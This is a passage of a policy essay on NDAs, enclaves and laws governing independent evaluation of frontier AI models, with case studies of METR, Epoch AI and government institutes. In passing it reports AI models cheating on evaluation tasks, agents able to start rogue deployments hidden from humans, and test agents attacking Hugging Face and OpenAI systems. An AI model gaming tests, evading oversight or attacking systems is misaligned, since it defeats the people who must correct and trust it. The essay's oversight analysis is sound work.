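- The engineers could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open-source parts. Some of Google's own code stayed in the enclave, and AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor check all of it against the approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.
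- Google has published the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys. They have to rely on an outside validation of the way it is built.
- Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what the enclave was running.

Google also owned the computers, and AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the machine's owner, but a determined and dishonest Google might have used the weaknesses above to read the questions.

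That is unlikely for a test whose score nobody would publish. An accident was more likely, and the pilot protected against that much better. The questions never entered Google's ordinary systems in readable form, so no routine log could have captured them and no training team could have picked them up by mistake. For AVERI, this was a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs.

The pilot is weaker evidence about the models that matter most for safety. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025 and described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. It fitted on one chip, but the largest models need many, and the partners have not yet shown that a group of connected enclaves can run one. The model had also been on sale for a year, so there was no launch date or undisclosed ability to protect, whereas an evaluator who tests a model before its release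 learns such secrets by taking part.

Government testers may gain the most from this technology, because some of their questions are secret by law. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a May meeting on ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights, points out that such questions may even be classified. The US standards agency NIST, which includes CAISI, has a 2026 programme of sequestered tests, whose contents are kept from developers. Withholding the questions beforehand doesn't fully protect them, because they must eventually reach the model. Either the developer hands over the model, the questions pass through the developer's servers, or the model and questions are brought together in a place that neither the developer nor the tester can look into.

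### What a sealed computer leaves undecided

PySyft lets the parties choose who receives the result, but it does not determine who may publish it. If OpenAI tested a model in an enclave under its published contract terms, the evaluator would still need written approval to release the score.

An enclave also does not stop a developer from choosing the most flattering result. Trask and colleagues open with a company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the one with the highest score. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta and places the tests before the release of Llama 4. Meta could have run all 27 tests in sealed enclaves and still published only the best result. To prevent this, somebody has to require developers to disclose how many versions they tested.

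Readers also need to know that the tested model is the one on sale. An enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, but this helps only if someone can compare it with the model that customers use. As a modest first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number that reveals nothing about how the model works. They think cryptography might eventually prove that two versions match.

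Enclaves suit a fixed list of questions much better than an investigation. METR, for example, adjusts its tools after each failure and tries again. In an enclave, the developer would have to approve each new piece of code, and a two-day wait for each attempt would be too long for an evaluator with three weeks of access. The developer could also infer from each new program what the evaluator had begun to suspect. Approving a flexible set of tools in advance would help, but the reviewers would have to consider everything the tools could do.

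Many tests of AI agents also need the model to browse websites or attack other computers, but an enclave is useful because it blocks most outside connections. The parties could put a simulated network inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might make hacking tests safer, because the machine would halt if the model altered its own weights or the software around it. This seems optimistic, because in the process they describe, the machine takes its fingerprints as the software loads and would need another check to detect later changes.

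Even if the weights stay in the enclave, an evaluator with deeper access can learn about them from the outputs. A single score reveals almost nothing, but white-box methods depend on thousands of readings from inside the model, which could reveal a good deal about its structure. One remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can reconstruct the details. The noise would also make the evaluator's measurements less accurate, so the parties would have to agree on how much accuracy to give up.

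Much of an audit does not involve running a model. An auditor might ask an engineer why the company ignored a warning, or read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Software can limit who opens the minutes, but once the auditor has heard the engineer's answer, only a promise keeps it secret.

Hidden tests can also be flawed, and outsiders who can't read the questions can't point out that, say, half of them are ambiguous. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, or that only tests touching on national security should stay fully private while the rest are more open. Either would help, but the public would then be relying on the accreditor's judgement of questions the public can't read.

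For these reasons, the parties still need a contract. It has to settle who pays for the machine, what happens if the host switches it off halfway through, how the evaluator may use the answers it has read, and who may publish. Tlaie and Farrell treat non-disclosure clauses, assessor training and agreed penalties as an extra layer around the technical protections, and warn that none of this should weaken whistleblower protections. The contract can be narrower than an ordinary NDA, since it need not include penalties for disclosing weights or questions that a party never received. But some people always have to know the secret material. Even AILuminate's hidden prompts came from data providers working under strict non-disclosure requirements.

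## The case for rules set by law or government agreement

Even when a model is tested in a sealed computer, somebody has to decide who may publish the result. So far the developer and the evaluator have usually decided this between themselves, without involving the people a dangerous model could harm. If they agree to keep quiet about a model that can attack power stations, they can honour their contract without warning the power companies.

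*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf was replying to a call for slower AI development from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A law could require a developer to give access to an evaluator it would not have invited, and could release the evaluator from a non-disclosure agreement when the public is in danger. The rules in force by December 2026 do more to secure access than to protect evaluators who speak out.

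### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Much of the practical detail is in a code of practice that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

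Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of that chapter deal with evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders assess a model for systemic risk, unless the developer has already shown the model to be comparably safe or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the chain of thought, readings from inside the model and the version with the fewest safeguards. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, at least a week longer than any outsider had with GPT-5.5 before its release.

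In return, evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. To qualify, an evaluator must therefore promise confidentiality, but the Code leaves the wording to the parties. A developer could ask evaluators only to protect its trade secrets, or it could propose clauses as broad as those OpenAI has published. It could even propose terms so harsh that every evaluator refused, then truthfully report that it had found nobody.

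The Code deals with publication less directly. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model and include any reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Samwald and colleagues add that evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but a contract that makes those findings confidential leaves an evaluator little such control.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. They may request only the data they strictly need. Unlike with an NDA, the developer does not write the terms, so it cannot extend them to cover an embarrassing result. It also has no right to approve the Commission's conclusions.

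Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model under Article 92 without the developer's invitation. It can do this when the documents it has requested are not enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

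An expert appointed by the Commission does not depend on the developer for a repeat invitation, so this power removes one of the main pressures on private evaluators. However, it is meant for investigations rather than routine checks before every release. Article 92 also does not require the Commission to publish its experts' findings.

### Agreements with government institutes

The American and British institutes test models only with the developer's consent. CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated partnerships dating from Joe Biden's presidency.

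The full agreements do not appear to be public. UK AISI's parent department has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, but they describe broad aims for cooperation rather than how staff must handle an unreleased model. Outsiders therefore know even less about these institutes' confidentiality terms than about OpenAI's contracts with private evaluators.

A newer American scheme has the same problem. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set out requirements for confidentiality, nondisclosure, computer security and intellectual property protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish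 it. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) covered that decision critically.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that Congress needed the full framework to write good legislation and that the public needed it to oversee the government. Both complaints are fair, and the government could publish its standard nondisclosure terms without revealing anything about a particular model.

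Breaches of official secrecy can also be prosecuted as crimes, whereas a developer has to sue an evaluator who breaks an NDA. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without authority commits a crime, and can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime to disclose certain information about subjects such as defence and intelligence, though it usually wouldn't cover an ordinary commercial secret.

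Freedom-of-information law lets anyone request a government agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The public has no such right against a private evaluator. A promise of confidentiality can help the agency argue for an exemption, but the records remain subject to the law.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019) that information counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's notes on its training methods would easily meet that test. CAISI's own scores are a harder case because the government produced them, although a court might protect any part that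 reveals what the developer supplied.

Similarly, the exemption in British law for information received in confidence covers only what a public body obtained from someone else. UK AISI would more naturally cite commercial interests or national security to keep its own findings secret, and officials who rely on those exemptions must normally weigh the public interest in disclosure.

### Laws that override an NDA

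OpenAI's published exceptions paragraph allows disclosures that the law requires, but no law requires most warnings. An evaluator who wants to give one voluntarily needs a rule that overrides the contract. Several American rules do this for some people:

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 | Any individual, including an evaluator's staff | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
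| Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Any individual, including an evaluator's staff | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's own employees who work on the most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
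| Illinois' SB 315, in force from January 2027 | "Covered employees" | The same | Two state authorities, federal authorities and certain colleagues |

The evaluator in the earlier example, who finds in March that an unreleased snapshot can break into industrial control systems, may have no violation of law to report, because training such a model is not in itself illegal. The trade-secret immunity would then not help. If the developer later told the public that its tests had found no such ability, the evaluator could report that as a violation, because California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Even then, the immunity is from liability under trade-secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract. A court might well refuse to punish an honest report to the authorities, but the evaluator could not be sure of that in advance.

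Under the SEC's rule, nobody may impede an individual from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to employees, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle charges over agreements with its clients. For an evaluator, the most obvious use is to report that a developer has misled investors about safety. Karpf mentions that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would add to the statements that investors rely on. But the rule does not cover a danger that the developer has described truthfully to investors.

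California's law is much closer to what evaluators need, because it protects people who report a sufficiently serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's researchers do similar work but are not covered, because the developer does not employ them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

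DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* forbids a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from making a protected report. The law also creates a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. An outside evaluator could use that channel, but the ban on contracts that prevent reporting would not protect them.

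European law is broader than California's. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and a contract cannot waive its protections. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. An outside evaluator is therefore in a stronger position in Europe than in California, at least if there is a breach to report.

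### Safe harbours for researchers who sign nothing

A researcher can avoid an NDA by testing a released model as an ordinary customer, but the developer's terms of service may forbid the attempts to defeat safeguards that a safety test requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure.

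The first is a promise not to sue researchers. The second is a promise not to suspend their accounts, perhaps with an independent body to approve researchers in advance or hear their appeals. The second may matter more from day to day, because a company can close an account in seconds and the researcher may never learn whether the research or an automatic filter was the reason.

The EU Code later made a version of this idea a commitment. Its signatories must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access for research after a model's release, and must not train on their inputs or the model's outputs without permission. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not exposing users' private data. Evaluators must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but under the Code a developer cannot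 use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the finding would increase the risk.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts do not specify such a time limit. A private contract for testing unreleased models could include the same limit, perhaps with the 30 days starting when the model is released.

Outside the Code, protection depends on each company's own policies. Developers commonly promise not to sue people who report security flaws under their disclosure rules. But such a promise may not protect a researcher who persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, because that is a failure of the model's training rather than a conventional software flaw. Bug bounties cover some of these cases, but joining one can require signing an NDA, as with OpenAI's biology bounty. Safe harbours also don't give researchers access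 to models before release.

### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company is following its own published safety framework, which is narrower than checking whether its models are safe.

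The law requires the developer to give the auditor all the material it needs, but it still allows an NDA. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality requirements.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its computer security, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This improves on a contract that lets the developer suppress the entire report. A developer that fails to publish can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

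Nobody independent checks the redactions. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. If a company redacted a damaging paragraph as a trade secret, the officials responsible for enforcing the law would see the same redacted version as the public. The auditor would know what had been removed, but could be under a duty of confidentiality. Even if the full report reached the state, the law would exempt both it and the auditor's notes from freedom-of-information requests.

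### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would fix much of this. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Large developers would face an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed evaluator, called an "independent verification organisation". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines very large developers as companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, measured over three years.

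The licensed evaluator would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own rules. The text of the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers several matters that OpenAI's contract excerpts leave to the developer:

- Confidentiality requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The evaluator has to describe any material limit on its access in its report.
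- The evaluator sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before officials see it.
- If the evaluator learns that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The developer must publish the report within 30 days, and may redact only what is reasonably necessary on listed grounds.
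- Officials can obtain the full report and its supporting material. If one of them considers a redaction too broad, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review it within 30 days.

In the March example, an evaluator who judged that the snapshot posed an imminent catastrophic risk would no longer have to choose between honoring its contract and doing what it thought was right, because the law would require a warning. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Less serious failures could still go into the regular reports, which would come at least every six months.

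The June draft of the proposal, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), let developers impose "access limitations" on evaluators. The July bill dropped those words. But the draft also had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, and the summary of the July bill lists no such section. The July bill thus protects the evaluator's official report better than it protects an individual who thinks the report is wrong.

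The bill has other weaknesses. It gives the evaluator no express right to publish its own report, and only officials can start a dispute over a redaction. Its rules for the annual audits of large developers are also inconsistent. One clause gives officials access to the redacted report on request, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes with redactions. The bill should state which clause prevails, because the second would correct the main fault of the Illinois law.

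OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Congress has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on auditing, a clause its sponsors aim partly at Illinois. If Congress passed the bill with weaker redaction rules, it could block stronger state rules.

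### The White House Accord and evaluators inside the companies

The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord six companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company has agreed to hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January, it should aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance.

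None of the five published commitments covers what the auditor may see or publish, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A company could keep every promise by hiring a firm under a strict NDA and showing the results only to its directors. That might still improve safety, since directors can demand changes, but customers and the public would have to take the outcome on trust.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the pace at which they improve their models. Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators came from that essay. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies.

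A legal requirement would have a clear advantage over Anthropic's present arrangement with METR, because the company could not end it after an unwelcome finding. But the right to work inside a company does not include the right to publish. An embedded evaluator reads internal messages and sees unfinished research, so the company will have more to redact than after an ordinary test. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore need to set its own limits on redaction and require someone outside the company to apply them, as the FRONTIER Act does for licensed evaluators.

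### Capture, delay and official secrecy

One common objection is regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. Critics often mean that large companies favour expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. This argument is not very persuasive against the FRONTIER Act, because its costliest duties apply only to companies spending billions on AI.

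A better reason for concern is companies' influence over the details of the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comment on the draft federal framework, including its rules on secrecy, while the public could not read even the final version. The FRONTIER Act would also have developers choose and hire their own licensed evaluators, which would leave the evaluators dependent on a few clients. To address this, the bill provides for an annual report to Congress on whether evaluators remain independent and for the power to revoke licences. Having the government assign evaluators to companies would be a more direct solution.

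Law is also slow. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would give very large developers up to a year after the government licensed the first available evaluator. By contrast, Anthropic admitted METR's team about a month after Amodei's September essay. A statute that specified particular tests would soon be out of date, because developers release new models every few months. This is a good reason to keep technical methods out of legislation, but it matters less for rules on publication, since a deadline for redactions or a right to warn the authorities would suit next year's models as well as this year's.

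Proponents of regulation have most trouble answering the objection that governments also keep secrets, and not always for the public's benefit. An intelligence agency that learned of a model's unusual hacking ability might prefer to use that ability before anyone else found out. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act permit redactions for national security, and the developer and the government could both want to make them. Freedom-of-information law would help little because it exempts properly classified records. An evaluator who disclosed a classified finding could also face prison, rather than the lawsuit they would face for breaking an NDA to publish it.

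## Who decides what the public learns

All the engagements described here were voluntary, so they provide much better evidence about NDAs, and proposals to limit them, than about the law. The best evidence is usually a note from the evaluator on what it could see, what the company could remove and whether the removals mattered. METR seems to publish such notes more regularly than other evaluators, which is why it appears most often in this history.

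### FrontierMath, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed in a new version of its paper that OpenAI had funded the work.

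Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained in a forum comment the following month that the contract had forbidden Epoch AI to reveal who was paying, or that OpenAI could see much of the test, until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told only some contributors that an AI lab was involved, and had not named the lab. Besiroglu called this a mistake and wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's special access. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

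OpenAI had both the problems and the solutions for most of the test, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to a smaller holdout set so that it could check OpenAI's results independently. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had reported a higher score, but it had tested a different version and probably gave it more computing power, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated.

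This secrecy hid a conflict of interest from the people who wrote the questions and from early readers of the results. It did not keep anything dangerous from the public. A technical safeguard that kept the solutions from OpenAI would have removed the need to rely on its verbal promise, but the contributors still would not have known who was paying. A standard rule that evaluators must be free to name their funders would have solved that problem without exposing OpenAI's trade secrets.

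### GPT-5, August 2025

METR tested GPT-5 under an NDA before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, no evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access before release.

An evaluator can measure a model carefully and still reach the wrong answer because it doesn't know something that the developer's staff know. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that the company either confirms or doesn't. METR later published the similar list that it gave to Anthropic. Three of the assumptions were:

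- The company has not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce one of the abilities under test.
- The model's chain of thought is not misleading. For example, the company has not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception, which could teach it to deceive without writing them down.
- The staff know of nothing else that is essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities.

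These answers are still unverified claims by the company. But a specific written answer is harder to give carelessly than a general assurance, and easier to check later. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

The public saw less than METR did. Lucas Sato of METR listed the removed material in a forum comment: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the removals didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable for a report that was never meant as formal oversight.

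The context about the interim report may matter more to outsiders than it did to METR. OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after receiving the report, and anyone judging that decision would want to know what OpenAI had just learned. METR was assessing how dangerous the model was, so it could truthfully report that removing the context made no difference to its assessment.

The case supports the view that an NDA is a sound starting point. METR received answers that OpenAI was unwilling to publish in full, and used them to publish a better-informed conclusion. OpenAI kept the same arrangement for its next major test with METR, which covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's November report again noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

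### Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic asked METR to criticise the company's own argument that its models were safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report on 28 October 2025, with an internal review and one by METR.

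METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic provided the text both with and without its planned redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR considered four things:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of material it was
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave
- whether Anthropic's interest in secrecy reasonably balanced the public's interest in knowing
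- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions justified. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into training Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the figure secret but recommended summarising the missing information. The final report disclosed that METR had received the estimate, so readers knew that an outsider had considered the evidence, although METR could not directly verify the figure either.

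METR's questions also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. In its checklist answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Someone with only the public text would have had little chance of finding this mistake, so it is good evidence that confidential access is useful.

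METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to find out whether they agreed with them, but had completed only one interview when it published. It could publish the checklist questions but not Anthropic's answers. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, as their mutual NDA required, and made no changes.

Anthropic also gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Evaluators of the same model may therefore need the developer's consent to discuss their findings with each other.

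METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, examined five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. These are small complaints, but they show that an outsider with the full text can check a company's reasons for secrecy. Under the Illinois audit law, by contrast, state officials have no explicit right to see what a company has removed.

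Anthropic could still veto the whole review. It did not use that power, but METR reworded one minor criticism during Anthropic's publication review to reveal less about how training had changed between two models. METR had permission to say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. That permission makes a veto much less attractive to a company, because people who know about a review will notice if it never appears.

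The next review was a harder test of Anthropic's restraint. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

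Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had in effect counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the overall conclusion about risk, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without signs of such automation.

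METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) updates the original review to account for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both versions and recommended the original to readers. That was a good decision, because otherwise Anthropic could have fixed the error without leaving a public trace. Anthropic again had a general veto over publication but redacted nothing this time.

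This is the best evidence that a company can hold an approval right without using it to suppress criticism. It does not prove that the right is harmless, because METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. METR itself wants companies to have only a right to redact in future.

The May review also shows the limits of commenting on redactions. Anthropic had no specific redactions for METR to assess, but its report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A company that wants to avoid comment on a sensitive passage could omit it from the first draft.

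Timing affects what the public can do with a review. The October 2025 review came out on the same day as Anthropic's report, so people could read the criticism alongside the company's argument. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The reviews of that report came after most of the press coverage had ended. METR's *Updates* dates the review of the misalignment section to 20 October and the review of the automated research section to 5 November.

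### The Frontier Risk Report, May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was the first of these exercises to cover several developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined the agents that each company used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments.

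METR concluded that AI agents at the four participating companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments very hard to shut down. The companies had all taken part knowing that they could not veto such a finding.

However, each company could redact or anonymise its own information, or make a "silent exit" from the exercise before approving that information for release. A company that disliked its private report could therefore withdraw its own evidence, but it could not change METR's conclusions.

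The report opens with a redaction statement, in which the evaluator tells readers whether the removed material mattered. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It admitted that importance was a subjective judgement, and that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, though METR did not qualify the statement because of them. Readers can reasonably infer that including these details would not have changed METR's conclusions, but it is less clear whether it would have changed how convincing readers found them.

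### GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026

A month later, METR again worked under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated some of the answers it had given for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

METR (2026) published results that were awkward for both the AI company and METR. The model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. This affected METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second estimate was far beyond what the tasks could reliably measure.

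METR therefore relied partly on other evidence, including test scores OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. According to a footnote, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and METR reported that it had not changed its own conclusions or tone as a result. But that understanding was not in the contract, so OpenAI could have ignored it if the conclusion had been alarming.

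METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. It also defended the arrangement as a way to try out new methods without the extra difficulty of formal oversight. This defence is fair for an experiment, but it becomes weaker as companies repeat the arrangement with one model after another and the public comes to expect an outside opinion at each launch.

### The investigation at OpenAI, August 2026

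In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, went to OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the agreement in unusual detail.

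OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen during training
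- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were any good.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although related incidents had begun in May and the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives a narrower window, starting on 7 July, which matches the data the investigators mostly used. OpenAI's own report covered the full period, but METR did not see it before publication or check it.

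Choosing the questions can affect what the public learns more than redaction does, because readers can see where text was blacked out but not which questions nobody was allowed to ask. METR deserves credit for listing the excluded subjects, which it could do because OpenAI had agreed from the start to let it describe the general scope and terms.

The investigators had planned one two-day visit but spent six days on site after OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. After they complained in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off research access.

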